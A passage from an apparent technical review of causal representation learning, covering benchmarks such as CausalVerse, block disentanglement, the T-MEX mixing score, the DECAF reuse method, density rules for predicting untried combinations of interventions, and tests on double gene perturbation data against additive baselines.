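*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses simulated scenes that look realistic and contain many more variables. The dataset has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of physical processes, robots, traffic and people in rooms. Each of the 24 scenes has between 3 and 129 causal variables, and users can change the simulation to satisfy or violate a method's assumptions.

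They first ran several methods on scenes that did not satisfy the assumptions, as a newcomer might. Averaged over three physical scenes, the scores were:

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

A high R² with a low MCC means that an encoder kept the information but did not separate the variables. This is expected for the contrastive and multiview methods, because their theory only guarantees that they recover blocks of variables. Sufficient Change should separate individual variables, but it requires more environments than the four views in these scenes. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough environments, the method's MCC clearly improved. When they gave Sufficient Change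 wrong environment labels in another test, its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. On two video scenes, no method for time series had an MCC above 0.26.

Real photographs raise a different problem, because someone has to decide what the true causal graph is. *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data* (Sadeghi and Abd Almageed, 2026) reviews commonly used datasets and reports that most studies with real images rely on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of faces. One popular version uses four yes-or-no attributes and a graph in which gender causes people to have their eyes open, although no evidence supports that link. The graph in another version implies that age and gender are independent, but they are clearly dependent in the photographs, according to a statistical test.

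Other researchers had dealt with this dependence by removing photographs until the two attributes became independent. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed argue that an unmeasured common cause may explain the dependence, in which case the graph is incomplete and removing photographs hides the problem. For example, the way photographers or websites select celebrities could link the two attributes. A low SHD on such data only means that the learned graph is close to the one a person drew, which may be incomplete.

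Their study also examines whether published code is available and whether repeated runs match the original results. They propose combining scores for image quality, separation of variables, graph recovery and counterfactuals into one number. This would make methods easier to rank, but a method that produces sharp images but fails to separate the variables might outrank one that is safer to intervene with. The separate scores are therefore more useful for predicting interventions.

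### Recovering a block instead of each variable

One response to these failures is to aim for less. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, try to separate the variables that interventions changed from the ones that no intervention changed, without separating the changed variables from each other. The interventions can be soft and can have several unknown targets. Their theorem replaces the usual rules about each intervention with two conditions on the whole set:

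1. Every direct cause of a variable in the block must also be in the block.
2. The interventions must change the distribution in enough different ways to cover every direction within the block.

In the drug example, interventions on X and M could identify {X, M} as a block, because M's only cause, X, is in the block. Interventions on M and Y could not identify {M, Y}, because X affects M from outside the block. The method uses the score differences from the previous section and pushes any non-zero entries into the part of the representation reserved for the block. The theorem still requires noiseless mixing, independent samples and a known number of latent variables.

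The researchers tested the approach on simulated images of a robot arm from two cameras, with the six joint angles as the latent variables. They began with data that satisfied the stricter assumptions for recovering each joint separately. The average squared error was 0.105 square radians, or a typical error of about 19 degrees. RoboPEPP, a supervised system, had an average squared error of 0.153 with labels for 1% of the data, 0.081 with labels for 5% and 0.006 with labels for all of it. The unlabelled method was therefore about as accurate as RoboPEPP trained on roughly a few thousand labelled poses, although it also needed 1,000 samples with known angles to convert its outputs into the right units.

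They then switched to continuous video, in which consecutive frames are not independent and moving one joint also moves others slightly. This violates the conditions of the block theorem too. With 32 learned variables, the ones reserved for the block predicted the joint angles with an R² of 0.61, up from 0.23 without the block penalty. All 32 together reached 0.67. So the penalty concentrated most of the information about the joint angles in the reserved variables, but this doesn't mean that any learned variable matches a single joint.

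These results are encouraging about imperfect interventions. But because all the images came from a simulator, the results provide little evidence about the noise that probably made the contrastive method fail in the light tunnel.

### Treating learned variables as measurements

Whether an imperfect representation is good enough depends on its use. Yao and colleagues suggest treating each learned variable as a measurement of one or more true variables, as a thermometer reading is a measurement of temperature. They consider a representation valid for a particular causal calculation if the measurements give the same answer as the true variables would, even if it isn't valid for other calculations.

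A learned representation can be imperfect and still be good enough to adjust for a common cause. When physicians prescribed by blood pressure, an analyst had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure. A learned variable that measures blood pressure on a curved scale would work just as well, because patients with equal readings still have equal pressures. If there were several common causes, it would be enough to recover them as a block, meaning that the learned variables could mix them together as long as the mixture lost no information and contained nothing else.

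The scale and sign of a learned variable matter much more when it represents the treatment or the outcome. In the drug example, raising X by 1 raises M by 2. If the learned version of X is 10X and the learned version of M is −M, the estimated effect is −0.2. Identifiability theorems can't prevent this, because they leave the scale and sign of each variable undetermined. We can still use the learned variables to test whether X and M are dependent and to estimate their mutual information, but not to find how much M changes in real units. That requires measuring both variables directly or calibrating the learned ones against known values.

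| Role of the learned variable | Unknown scale | Mixed with other variables |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause to adjust for | Harmless if no information is lost | Harmless only among the common causes |
| Treatment or outcome | Makes the size of the effect meaningless | Changes the question |

Yao and colleagues propose a score called T-MEX to check for unwanted mixing. For each learned variable and each true variable, a statistical test checks whether they are still dependent among cases where all the other true variables are equal. The score is the number of results that differ from the intended pattern. The encoder that outputs X + M, M + Y and X + Y has an MCC of 0.98, but each output depends on one variable that it shouldn't, so the ideal test gives a T-MEX of 3, compared with 0 for perfect separation.

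In a simulation, the researchers trained an encoder to recover a common cause and then contaminated its output with small amounts of two other variables. The contaminated output still predicted the common cause with an R² of 0.94, but T-MEX rose from an average of 0.12 to 2.0. Errors in the estimated treatment effect were more closely related to T-MEX than to R². Like MCC, T-MEX requires a sample in which the true variables are known, and its tests become less reliable as the number of variables grows.

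A test with real videos shows why accuracy isn't enough to check a learned representation. Biologists filmed groups of three ants after randomly exposing some of them to a treatment, to learn how it affected grooming. People had labelled only some of the footage, so the researchers trained 2,400 classifiers to label the rest. Some classifiers with over 80% accuracy produced labels that depended on the treatment even after accounting for the ants' actual behaviour, and these classifiers gave significantly worse estimates of the treatment's effect.

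For example, suppose that ants groom in 20% of frames with or without the treatment. A classifier wrongly labels 10% of all treated frames as grooming and misses grooming in 10% of all untreated frames. It is 90% accurate in both groups, but it labels 30% of treated frames and 10% of untreated frames as grooming. The treatment therefore appears to increase grooming by 20 percentage points, although it has no effect.

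### Reusing learned variables in a new environment

If causal mechanisms are independent, most of a representation should remain usable when conditions change. *Towards the Reusability and Compositionality of Causal Representations* (Talon, Lippe and colleagues, 2024) presents DECAF, a method that detects which learned variables still work and changes only the rest. Like CITRIS, DECAF needs time series with known intervention targets.

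Their main example is the video game Pong. In the original environment, interventions change the ball's horizontal or vertical position. In the new one, they change its distance from the centre or its angle, while the paddles work as before. DECAF then proceeds as follows:

1. In the original environment, learn the variables and train a classifier to predict which of them someone has just intervened on.
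2. Run the classifier in the new environment. If its rate of false alarms for a variable has changed by more than a set threshold, mark that variable as changed.
3. Keep the unmarked variables as they are.
4. Train an invertible network to convert the marked variables into new ones, each of which corresponds to a single intervention target in the new environment.

False alarms are a useful signal because the classifier learns how each variable normally moves. When a variable starts to move differently, the classifier tends to mistake the new movement for an intervention.

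DECAF can also combine variables from several environments. Suppose one version of Pong has separately controlled paddles, but the ball's position is described by distance and angle. Another uses horizontal and vertical ball positions, but interventions always move both paddles together, so no method can separate them. For a new game with separate paddles and horizontal and vertical ball positions, DECAF takes the paddles from the first version and the ball from the second.

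Talon and colleagues combined DECAF with four existing CRL methods, including CITRIS, and trained the original representations on 250,000 samples. They tested adaptation on Pong, on coloured tiles controlled by six variables, and on images of a three-dimensional object with ten variables such as position, rotation and colour. They report accurate representations in the new environments after only a few samples.

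These experiments support reuse under favourable conditions. The new variables had to describe the same underlying state as the old ones, so the tests did not cover a game with an extra ball. For three of the four methods, the researchers also used the true variables to identify the learned ones. DECAF can reuse only what the original method learned correctly, which would be little after a failure like that of CITRIS in the light tunnel.

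The Causal Triplet benchmark, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests transfer by giving a network two images, from before and after an action on an object. The network has to identify the action in conditions that differ from those in training. Networks that received information about the separate objects or variables did significantly better than ones with ordinary representations, so a correct representation seems to help with transfer. But the causal representation learning methods of the time struggled to find that structure on their own.

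### A checklist for learned representations

The order of these checks matters, because a failure at one step makes the later ones uninformative.

1. Label a few thousand cases and train the same encoder on the labels. If it can't predict the variables even then, the raw data may not contain them, or the encoder may be unsuitable.
2. Reproduce the method's published results. Then simulate the system of interest, first without noise and then with realistic noise, and see when the method breaks down.
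3. Train on the real data from several starting points. If the learned graphs disagree, don't rely on any of them.
4. Compare the learned variables with the labelled cases. Look at the whole table of correlations, not just the MCC, and work out what score an encoder would get by copying one variable. Then test for unwanted mixing, as T-MEX does.
5. Make a physical change with a known target that was not part of the training data. Only the learned versions of the target and its effects should respond.
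6. Write down the causal question. If a learned variable is the treatment or the outcome, calibrate it against direct measurements. If it is only a common cause to adjust for, check that it has lost no information and contains nothing that the treatment affects.
7. In a new environment, repeat the fifth check for each variable before reusing it, and retrain only those that fail.

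## Predicting combinations of interventions that were never tried

The simplest way to predict what two interventions do together is to add their separate effects. This additive baseline needs only three averages:

predicted mean = mean under the first + mean under the second − baseline mean

In the drug example, X := 1 + noise, M := 2X + noise and Y := 3M + noise, so Y averages 6 without intervention. Setting the dose X to 2 raises Y's average to 12. Adding 3 to M's mechanism instead, as a second source of the same drug might, gives M := 2X + 3 + noise and raises Y's average to 15. For both interventions together, the additive baseline predicts 12 + 15 − 6 = 21. This is correct, because M then averages 7 and Y averages 3 × 7 = 21.

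Now suppose the second intervention is a pump that holds the blood concentration at 5. On its own, do(M = 5) also gives Y a mean of 15, so the additive baseline is 21 again. The true mean under both interventions is 15, because the pump keeps M at 5 whatever the dose.

| First intervention | Second intervention | Mean of Y under each alone | Mean under both | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
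| do(X = 2) | Add 3 to M | 12 and 15 | 21 | 21 |
| do(X = 2) | do(M = 5) | 12 and 15 | 15 | 21 |

### When effects add

In a linear SCM, interventions that only add constants to mechanisms always have additive effects on the means, because the effect of each constant doesn't depend on the others. The effects of hard interventions also add if neither target affects the other. They don't add when one target lies on a path from the other target to the outcome. In the chain X → M → Y, for example, fixing M removes the arrow from X to M, which blocks the effect of X on Y through M. If X also affected Y directly, that direct effect would remain.

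Effects can also fail to add because a mechanism is nonlinear. Suppose Y := M² + noise, and the mean of Y is 9 without intervention, 17 under do(X = 2), and 30 under an intervention that adds 3 to M's mechanism. The additive baseline for the combination is 38, but the actual mean is 50. The same increase in M raises Y more when M is already high, so the effects don't add even though neither intervention blocks the other.

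The second drug source and the pump both give an average Y of 15, so telling them apart requires the rest of the data. With the second source, patients on higher doses still have higher concentrations, and with the pump they don't. A method that can predict both combinations therefore has to use the joint distribution of the variables and not just the mean of the outcome.

### A rule for interventions on separate mechanisms

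Let P₀ be the joint density at baseline, P₁ the density under an intervention on X alone, and P₂ the density under an intervention on M alone. Each has one factor per mechanism:

P₀ = p(X) · p(M | X) · p(Y | M)

P₁ = p₁(X) · p(M | X) · p(Y | M)

P₂ = p(X) · p₂(M | X) · p(Y | M)

If the mechanisms are independent, applying both interventions replaces both factors and leaves the third alone. The result is p₁(X) · p₂(M | X) · p(Y | M), which equals

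P₁ · P₂ / P₀

The product P₁ · P₂ contains the two new factors, the baseline factors that should remain, and one extra copy of every baseline factor. Dividing by P₀ removes the extra copies. For three interventions on three mechanisms, the rule is P₁ · P₂ · P₃ / P₀².

The rule handles both combinations from the drug example. Suppose the first intervention draws X from a normal distribution with mean 2. If the second draws M from a distribution with mean 5 regardless of X, the rule gives Y a mean of 15. If the second instead adds 3 to M's mechanism, the rule gives Y a mean of 21. Unlike the additive baseline, which adds means, this rule adds the logarithms of densities.

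In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) derive the rule for one upstream and one downstream intervention. They point out that the separate components may exist only in an unknown latent space. The rule still holds if an invertible mixing function turns those components into the raw data. The function's stretching factor, which cancelled in the score differences, appears once after the division, as it should in the density of the raw data. In principle, someone could therefore apply the rule directly to images or gene measurements without recovering the causal variables or drawing a graph.

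The formula requires that the two interventions change different mechanisms. Suppose that two drugs each double the variance of the noise in M from 1 to 2. The terms for the two doubled variances and the baseline variance then cancel, making every value of M equally likely, which isn't a valid probability distribution. The true result depends on how the drugs interact, which the three densities don't show.

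The rule also requires positive densities. If P₀ is zero somewhere, the formula divides by zero there, and the data don't determine what the combination does. Holding X at exactly 2 causes a related problem, because a distribution concentrated on one value has no density, so the example above used random draws. When variables take a few discrete values, the rule works for do(X = 1) if every combination of values sometimes occurs at baseline.

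### When several interventions affect the same process

Some interventions probably share a mechanism, in which case a few combinations need testing. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues use an interventional factor model to work out which combinations to test. The model represents the joint density as a product of positive functions, called factors, and specifies which interventions alter each factor. The factors have no direction, so the model allows feedback loops and unmeasured common causes, and an intervention can affect several variables at once.

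Take three interventions, each on or off, where the first two alter one factor and the last two alter another. In the switch notation, the triple combination is

P(1,1,1) ∝ P(1,1,0) · P(0,1,1) / P(0,1,0)

The symbol ∝ means "equal after rescaling to a total probability of 1". Similarly, P(1,0,1) ∝ P(1,0,0) · P(0,0,1) / P(0,0,0). So six of the eight environments determine the other two. If ten interventions formed a row in which only neighbours shared a factor, 20 of the 1,024 environments would determine the rest.

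Their first theorem covers cases where the overlaps between factors form a tree, as in this row. The training data must include, for each factor, every combination of its own interventions with all the others switched off. All environments must also have the same support, meaning the same outcomes are possible in each. A second theorem drops the tree condition and reduces the problem to a set of linear equations. A solution specifies which densities to multiply and which to divide by. If there is no solution, then apart from rare coincidences no product or ratio of the available densities gives the answer.

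For instance, suppose that each pair of the three interventions shares a factor. The triple is still computable from the other seven environments:

P(1,1,1) ∝ P(0,0,0) · P(1,1,0) · P(1,0,1) · P(0,1,1) / [P(1,0,0) · P(0,1,0) · P(0,0,1)]

*Concept Modulation Models* extends this reasoning to latent variables. It uses the difference between the latent log-density in a given condition and at baseline. When interventions act on separate mechanisms, the difference for a combination is the sum of the differences for the individual interventions, which is the density rule again. The paper proves that two models that agree on every tested condition will agree on an untested one exactly when the relationship between their log-density differences in the tested conditions also holds in the untested one. This requires some restriction on the model, as Kekić and colleagues found for single interventions.

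One corollary covers interactions of limited size. If interventions interact at most in pairs, data on the baseline, every single intervention and every pair are enough to predict all larger combinations. For ten interventions, this means 56 environments instead of 1,024. If they can also interact in threes, the number rises to 176. An experimenter can use these theoretical results to calculate how much testing a given assumption saves, but still has to decide whether the assumption is true. Testing a few combinations that the rule predicts would be a good start.

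Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested their approach on two biological systems. The first was based on the 2005 immune cell data, with four interventions. They trained the models on the baseline and the four single interventions, then used them to predict the other 11 combinations. The second was a simulated network of ten bacterial genes, with 11 training environments and all 45 pairs to predict. Neither source included joint interventions, so the researchers fitted simulators to the data and used their outputs as the ground truth. They built two simulators of each system, one from a causal graph and one from a factor model.

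The causal graph methods and the factor models each did best on data simulated with their own kind of structure, though some versions of the factor model did well on both kinds of data. More surprisingly, an ordinary predictor that mapped the switches straight to the outcome did well in several tests. On the gene network, it performed almost the same as linear regression, which assumes that effects add. It did worse on the immune cell system, where the effects were less additive. Structure seems to help when interactions are strong, but otherwise there is little room for improvement.

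The researchers also found that fitting the whole factor model usually worked better than estimating each density ratio and multiplying the results, even though the theorems are about ratios. They also give prediction intervals for untested combinations that contain the outcome with at least a chosen probability in samples of any size. This guarantee assumes the density ratios are known, so it is weaker in practice, when they have to be estimated.

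### Combining interventions on latent variables

For latent mechanisms, the most direct guarantee comes from Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*. They assume that the mixing function is a polynomial and that the data include passive measurements and at least one intervention on every latent variable. The interventions can be soft, and their targets can be unknown. With unlimited data, their method then predicts the full distribution under any combination of the tested interventions, provided their targets all differ.

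The method can predict untried combinations of interventions without recovering each latent variable. With soft interventions, a learned variable may remain mixed with its causes, but every mixture the theorem allows implies the same distribution of raw measurements when two mechanisms change together.

The theorem requires that when someone changes X, the distribution of every weighted sum of a directly affected variable and the variables that aren't downstream of X (including X itself) must change. The drug example violates this condition because M − 2X is the noise in M, which doesn't respond to X. Zhang and colleagues show that many nonlinear systems satisfy the condition.

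Their practical version is a neural network that learns from separate groups of cells, because sequencing destroys a cell and nobody can measure it both with and without an intervention. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns an untreated cell's measurements into noise terms.
2. A learned SCM computes the latent variables from the noise. For each intervention, another network chooses one latent target and the size of a shift.
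3. A decoder turns the latent variables back into gene measurements.
4. Training compares the generated cells with real cells that received that intervention, and adjusts the networks until the two distributions match.

To predict a pair, the user applies both shifts in step 2.

The researchers used data from an experiment by Norman and colleagues that increased the activity of one or two of 105 genes in human cells. They trained the network on 8,907 untreated cells and the cells from the 105 single-gene interventions, and tested it on 112 gene pairs that were not in the training data. For the pairs, R² averaged 0.98 over all 5,000 measured genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that changed most. For single interventions, the averages were 0.99 and 0.95.

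The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because a prediction can score well over thousands of genes if most of them barely respond. The 0.88 is more informative, but the network may still have learned only to add two effects. For some gene pairs, the generated cells resembled the wrong group of cells, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the genes in each of those pairs may interact.

The theorem also may not cover every gene pair in this application. For the pair predictions, the researchers gave the network 105 latent variables, one per gene. In a separate analysis, they looked for the smallest set of latent variables that the interventions targeted, and found seven groups of genes. If the true number is close to seven, the theorem doesn't cover pairs of genes from the same group, because they share a target.

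### Shifts that add in a latent space

A different assumption lets interventions share targets but restricts their effects. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each intervention adds a fixed amount to each latent variable and that these amounts add up when interventions occur together. A nonlinear function then turns the latent variables into measurements, so the effects on the measurements needn't be additive.

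Their simulation shows the difference. Two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, produce a point in the plane with the coordinates

e^z₁ · cos z₂ and e^z₁ · sin z₂

Adding 1 to z₁ multiplies the point's distance from the origin by 2.72, and adding 1 to z₂ rotates the point by 57 degrees. Starting at (1, 0), the first intervention gives (2.72, 0) and the second gives (0.54, 0.84). Both together give (1.47, 2.29), while the additive baseline on the measurements predicts (2.26, 0.84).

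The theorem assumes normally distributed latent variables, a smooth and invertible mixing function, and a known number of latent variables. The training interventions must also shift the latent variables in enough different directions to span the whole latent space. The latent variables and the shifts are then identifiable up to a rotation or reflection. A rotation made it impossible to intervene on one coordinate in the earlier example of the ball, but it doesn't affect predictions for combined shifts, because the sum of two shifts is the same whichever way the axes point.

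The model can therefore predict any linear combination of tested interventions. A baseline and one experiment per gene are enough to predict the effect of intervening on any combination of those genes. The model cannot predict the effect of a gene that nobody has tested, alone or in combination, unless prior knowledge relates that effect to those of tested genes.

This model also fits the density rule, because shifting a normal distribution while keeping its variance fixed changes the log-density by an amount that is linear in the latent variables. Shifts of 3 and 1 to the same variable combine to 4 under the formula P₁ · P₂ / P₀, so the rule works here even though the interventions share a target. But the model can't represent blocking. The pump that holds M at 5 removes the influence of X, and no fixed shift does that. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that including interactions without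 losing the ability to extrapolate is an open problem.

In simulations, the network was almost perfectly accurate when the combined interventions shifted the latent variables to values covered by the training data. When the shifted values were mostly outside the training data, the network still predicted the right latent distribution, but its decoder had never received such inputs and got the measurements partly wrong. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming unlimited data from a normal distribution, which eventually cover every value. On real gene data, the network performed only as well as a linear version.

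### Extrapolating to stronger interventions

A new combination may also include actions at higher doses than any in the data. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with an approach called Rep4Ex. In its model, the actions A shift the latent variables Z linearly, Z determines the raw measurements, and an outcome Y can depend on Z through any smooth function. Unmeasured causes may affect both Z and Y.

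Regressing the outcome on the actions can't work here. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two systems can have the same average outcome under every tested action but different ones under stronger actions. Their method uses the variation in Z that the actions don't explain. Suppose that Z := A + V, where A stays between −1 and 1 and V is normally distributed with variance 1. Z is near 3 in some cases by chance, so the data contain some information about the outcome in that region, which Z would reach more often under a stronger action.

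The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an encoder so that, on average, its output depends linearly on the actions, and a decoder so that no information is lost.
2. Regress the encoder's output on the actions. What the regression leaves unexplained is the estimate of V.
3. Predict the outcome as one function of the encoder's output plus another function of V. The second function absorbs the influence of unmeasured common causes.
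4. For a new action, shift the encoder's output by the predicted amount and average the first function over all the estimated values of V.

If V can take any value and the smoothness conditions hold, unlimited data determine the average outcome for every action, however strong. The encoder only has to recover Z up to a linear transformation and a constant.

Limited data are a serious constraint, though. In the example with Z := A + V, setting A to 3 puts Z above 3 in half of all cases, but A = 1, the strongest action in the data, does so in only about 2%. In a simulation with one action, the method extrapolated almost perfectly when the training actions ranged over ±1.2 and less well when they ranged over ±0.2.

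The researchers ran experiments with 2, 4 and 10 actions. They trained the method on 10,000 cases in which every action lay between −1 and 1, then tested it on actions between −3 and −1. Its error was much lower than that of a network trained to predict the outcome from the actions, and similar to that of a method given the true latent variables.

Each of these training sets varied all the actions together, as the theorem requires. Data on one drug at a time wouldn't qualify, even with many different doses. Rep4Ex can therefore predict strong combinations from weak ones, but its guarantee doesn't cover predicting pairs from single interventions.

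### Estimating effects component by component

Some systems are already divided into components, and a modular model can use the same division. It has a separate network for each type of component, which predicts how that component responds to an intervention. The networks are connected in the same way as the real components. To predict how an untested arrangement will respond, the user rearranges the networks to match it.

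Suppose that extra memory saves 3 seconds on a database query with one scan and one sort, and 4 seconds on a query with two scans and one sort. If the time saved on each operation doesn't depend on the others, a scan saves 1 second and a sort saves 2, so a query with three scans and two sorts should save 7. If every query had exactly one scan and one sort, we couldn't calculate the savings for each operation from the total, but we could if we timed each operation separately. The prediction also fails if the operations compete for the same memory, which corresponds to two interventions sharing a mechanism.

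### How the guarantees compare

| Source | Main assumption | Training data | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues | Known list of which interventions share a factor | For each factor, all combinations of its interventions | Any combination |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each intervention changes one latent mechanism; polynomial mixing | Passive data and at least one intervention per latent variable | Combinations with different targets |
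| Saengkyongam and colleagues | Actions shift latent variables linearly | Actions varied together over some range | Average outcome of stronger actions |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Shifts add in a normally distributed latent space | Baseline and shifts in every latent direction | Linear combinations of tested interventions |
| *Concept Modulation Models* | Interactions only up to a certain size | All combinations up to that size | All larger combinations |

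The two results that allow real interactions between interventions both require data on some combinations.

### Why a correct rule can still produce wrong samples

Even when P₁ · P₂ / P₀ is exactly right, researchers still have to turn it into predictions. With thousands of genes or pixels, they can't evaluate the density at every point, so they draw samples from it instead, often with diffusion models. These models learn to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps, using an estimate of the score (the gradient of the log-density) at each noise level.

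Taking logarithms turns the density rule into a sum, so the score of the combination is S₁ + S₂ − S₀. A common shortcut is to compute this sum at every noise level and run the usual sampling steps. Soiffer and colleagues show that this generally samples from the wrong distribution, even with perfect scores. The sum is correct for the original data, but combining distributions after adding noise to each isn't the same as adding noise to their combination.

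Their simplest example uses two normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 0.1 and 10, each with a weight of one half. The combined density is the square root of one times the square root of the other, rescaled. Its variance is

1 / (½ · 1/0.1 + ½ · 1/10) = 1 / 5.05 ≈ 0.2

Adding noise with variance 1 should give the combined distribution a variance of about 1.2. But the two noisy distributions have variances of 1.1 and 11, and combining them gives 1 / (½ · 1/1.1 + ½ · 1/11) = 2. The sampler therefore follows the wrong scores as it removes the noise. With deterministic steps, it ends at a variance of √(0.1 × 10) = 1, which is five times too large. More extreme variances can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

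Summing the scores is exact, however, if the interventions act on separate groups of variables that are independent of each other at baseline, which in causal terms means that no arrow connects the groups. The chain from X to M doesn't meet this condition because arrows connect its variables.

Feynman-Kac correction reduces this sampling error. It runs many samples in parallel, tracks how far each has drifted from the intended distribution, and regularly discards some and copies others. Soiffer and colleagues tested whether it fixes the problem when a network has to learn the scores.

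The experiments used points in the plane. The first intervention gives the horizontal coordinate a variance of 10 and the vertical one a variance of 1, and the second does the reverse. Changing the baseline variance changes the target. The scores below are distances between generated and correct samples, averaged over 30 runs, so lower is better. The learned scores come from 10,000 training samples.

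| Baseline variance | Target variance | Learned, no correction | Learned, corrected | Exact, no correction | Exact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.395 | 2.821 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.852 | 2.832 | 0.638 | 0.082 |

In the first two rows, the target lies well inside the training data. The correction makes no difference in the first row, where summing scores is already exact, and helps in the second. In the last two rows, the correction works with exact scores but makes the results several times worse with learned scores.

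The third row is the most relevant to combining interventions, because each intervention changes only one coordinate and the density rule holds. In the target distribution, about 10% of points have both coordinates more than 3.16 from zero, compared with about 1 in 2,000 under either intervention alone. The network therefore has hardly any data in the region that matters for the combination, and its scores there are poor. The correction, which would be unnecessary with exact scores, uses these same scores to choose which samples to keep, so the errors determine which samples it ends up copying.

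More training data reduces the error slowly. Without correction, going from 100 to 10,000 samples lowers the error in the third row from 0.97 to 0.39, which is still more than three times the error with exact scores. Training a separate network for each condition gave worse results, probably because a shared network carries some structure over from one condition to the next.

Mixtures of several normal distributions gave a similar pattern. When the target was outside the training data, moderate correction reduced the error from 3.96 to 2.17, but more correction raised it to 2.67. The researchers also generated images of rooms with a couch and a second object. When the training data included many rooms with both, correction helped the model draw both. When such rooms made up under 2% of the images, the model sometimes drew a couch and a painting, which occupy different parts of the picture,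 but never a couch and a coffee table. Correction only made the images more distorted.

Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that no sampling technique can efficiently fix this for ordinary diffusion models, and recommend changing how the models are built or trained. Their evidence for the conjecture is experimental and comes mostly from small examples. The third row also suggests why separate mechanisms might help. A model with one network per coordinate would learn the wide horizontal spread from the first intervention and the wide vertical spread from the second, both of which are common in the data. It wouldn't need training examples of the new pairing. However, if another variable depended on both coordinates, its network would still receive pairs of inputs that were almost absent from the training data.

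## Double gene perturbations as a real test of combination

Human cells grown in a laboratory offer one of the few chances to compare predicted combinations of interventions with real ones. Researchers can use CRISPR, a tool that acts on chosen genes, to raise or lower the activity of one gene or of two at once, an intervention biologists call a perturbation. They then sequence the RNA in each cell to measure how active thousands of other genes are. Untreated cells and cells with gene A, gene B or both perturbed supply all four environments: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). CausalBench covered only interventions on one gene at a time, so it couldn't test combinations.

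### The Norman dataset and the additive baseline

Most tests use data that Norman and colleagues published in 2019. They used CRISPR activation to increase the activity of genes in K562 leukaemia cells. The version in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) has 100 single genes and 124 pairs, with measurements of 19,264 genes. Those pairs are only 2.5% of the ones that 100 genes can form. Other versions have 105 single genes and 131 pairs.

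Researchers usually divide the data in one of three ways:

- They train on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and test on the other half.
- They train on the single genes alone and test on pairs, sometimes setting aside a few pairs to choose between versions of a model. This is the task of predicting two interventions from each alone.
- They also hold out some single genes, and report results separately for pairs where the training data included both genes, one or neither.

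The additive baseline for genes A and B is

ŷ(A,B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(0)

Each y lists the average activity of each measured gene, and y(0) comes from untreated cells. The activities are on a logarithmic scale, so adding effects means multiplying activities. If activating A doubles the activity of a third gene and activating B triples it, the baseline predicts roughly a sixfold increase when both are activated.

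### Seven deep models against a sum

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on data from millions of cells. The developers of scGPT and scFoundation had said these models could predict the effects of gene interventions. The other three, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, were not designed for this, so the researchers added a linear model to convert their outputs into gene activities. The other two deep models were GEARS, which uses a graph of known relationships between genes, and CPA, which adds a learned vector for each intervention to a compressed description of the cell.

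The researchers trained every model on the 100 single genes and 62 of the pairs, then tested it on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. Their main measure of error was

√( Σ (predicted activity − observed activity)² )

with the sum over the 1,000 most active genes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, even though they had trained on pairs and the baseline had not. The result was the same for other sets of genes and for Pearson delta, the correlation between the predicted and observed changes from untreated cells.

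The researchers gave UCE and scBERT an advantage by filling in the true activity of the targeted genes after the intervention. They also asked the developers of all the models to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the researchers reported the original ones.

A model could have a larger overall error and still be better at finding pairs whose effects don't add. To check this, the researchers compared the effect of each of the 124 pairs on each of the 1,000 genes with the additive prediction. Most of the 124,000 differences fell in a narrow peak around zero, which the researchers treated as noise. They counted 5,035 differences, about 4%, as genetic interactions, using a threshold at which about 5% of the counted interactions should be false.

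Of the 124,000 values, 2.3% were buffering interactions, where the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two single effects, and 0.6% were synergistic, where it was larger. In most of the remaining interactions, the single effects had opposite signs, so neither label applied.

The researchers then counted a model as predicting an interaction wherever its prediction differed from the sum of the single effects by more than a threshold, and tried every threshold. No model detected interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. That baseline differs most from the sum where the single effects are large, so it amounts to guessing that large effects will buffer each other. The deep models also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and those predictions were seldom right.

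Many of the models' apparent interactions were failures to predict the single effects. For example, two haemoglobin genes were often among the top predicted interactions because most models predicted almost no change in them, although the individual interventions affected them strongly. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary across interventions.

The paper also tested interventions on single genes that were absent from the training data. No deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average of the training interventions. The most accurate method was a linear model that had learned from experiments on a different cell line how interventions resemble one another. Pretraining on passive data from millions of cells helped only slightly. This fits the causal hierarchy theorem, though the theorem doesn't predict how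 much passive data will help in practice.

### When every intervention looks alike

The choice of measure can make a model look much better than it is. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) examined ten datasets and found that many interventions shift cells in a similar direction. Norman and colleagues had chosen genes involved in the cell cycle and growth, so their treated cells share many differences from untreated ones. In another dataset, 46% of treated cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of untreated cells.

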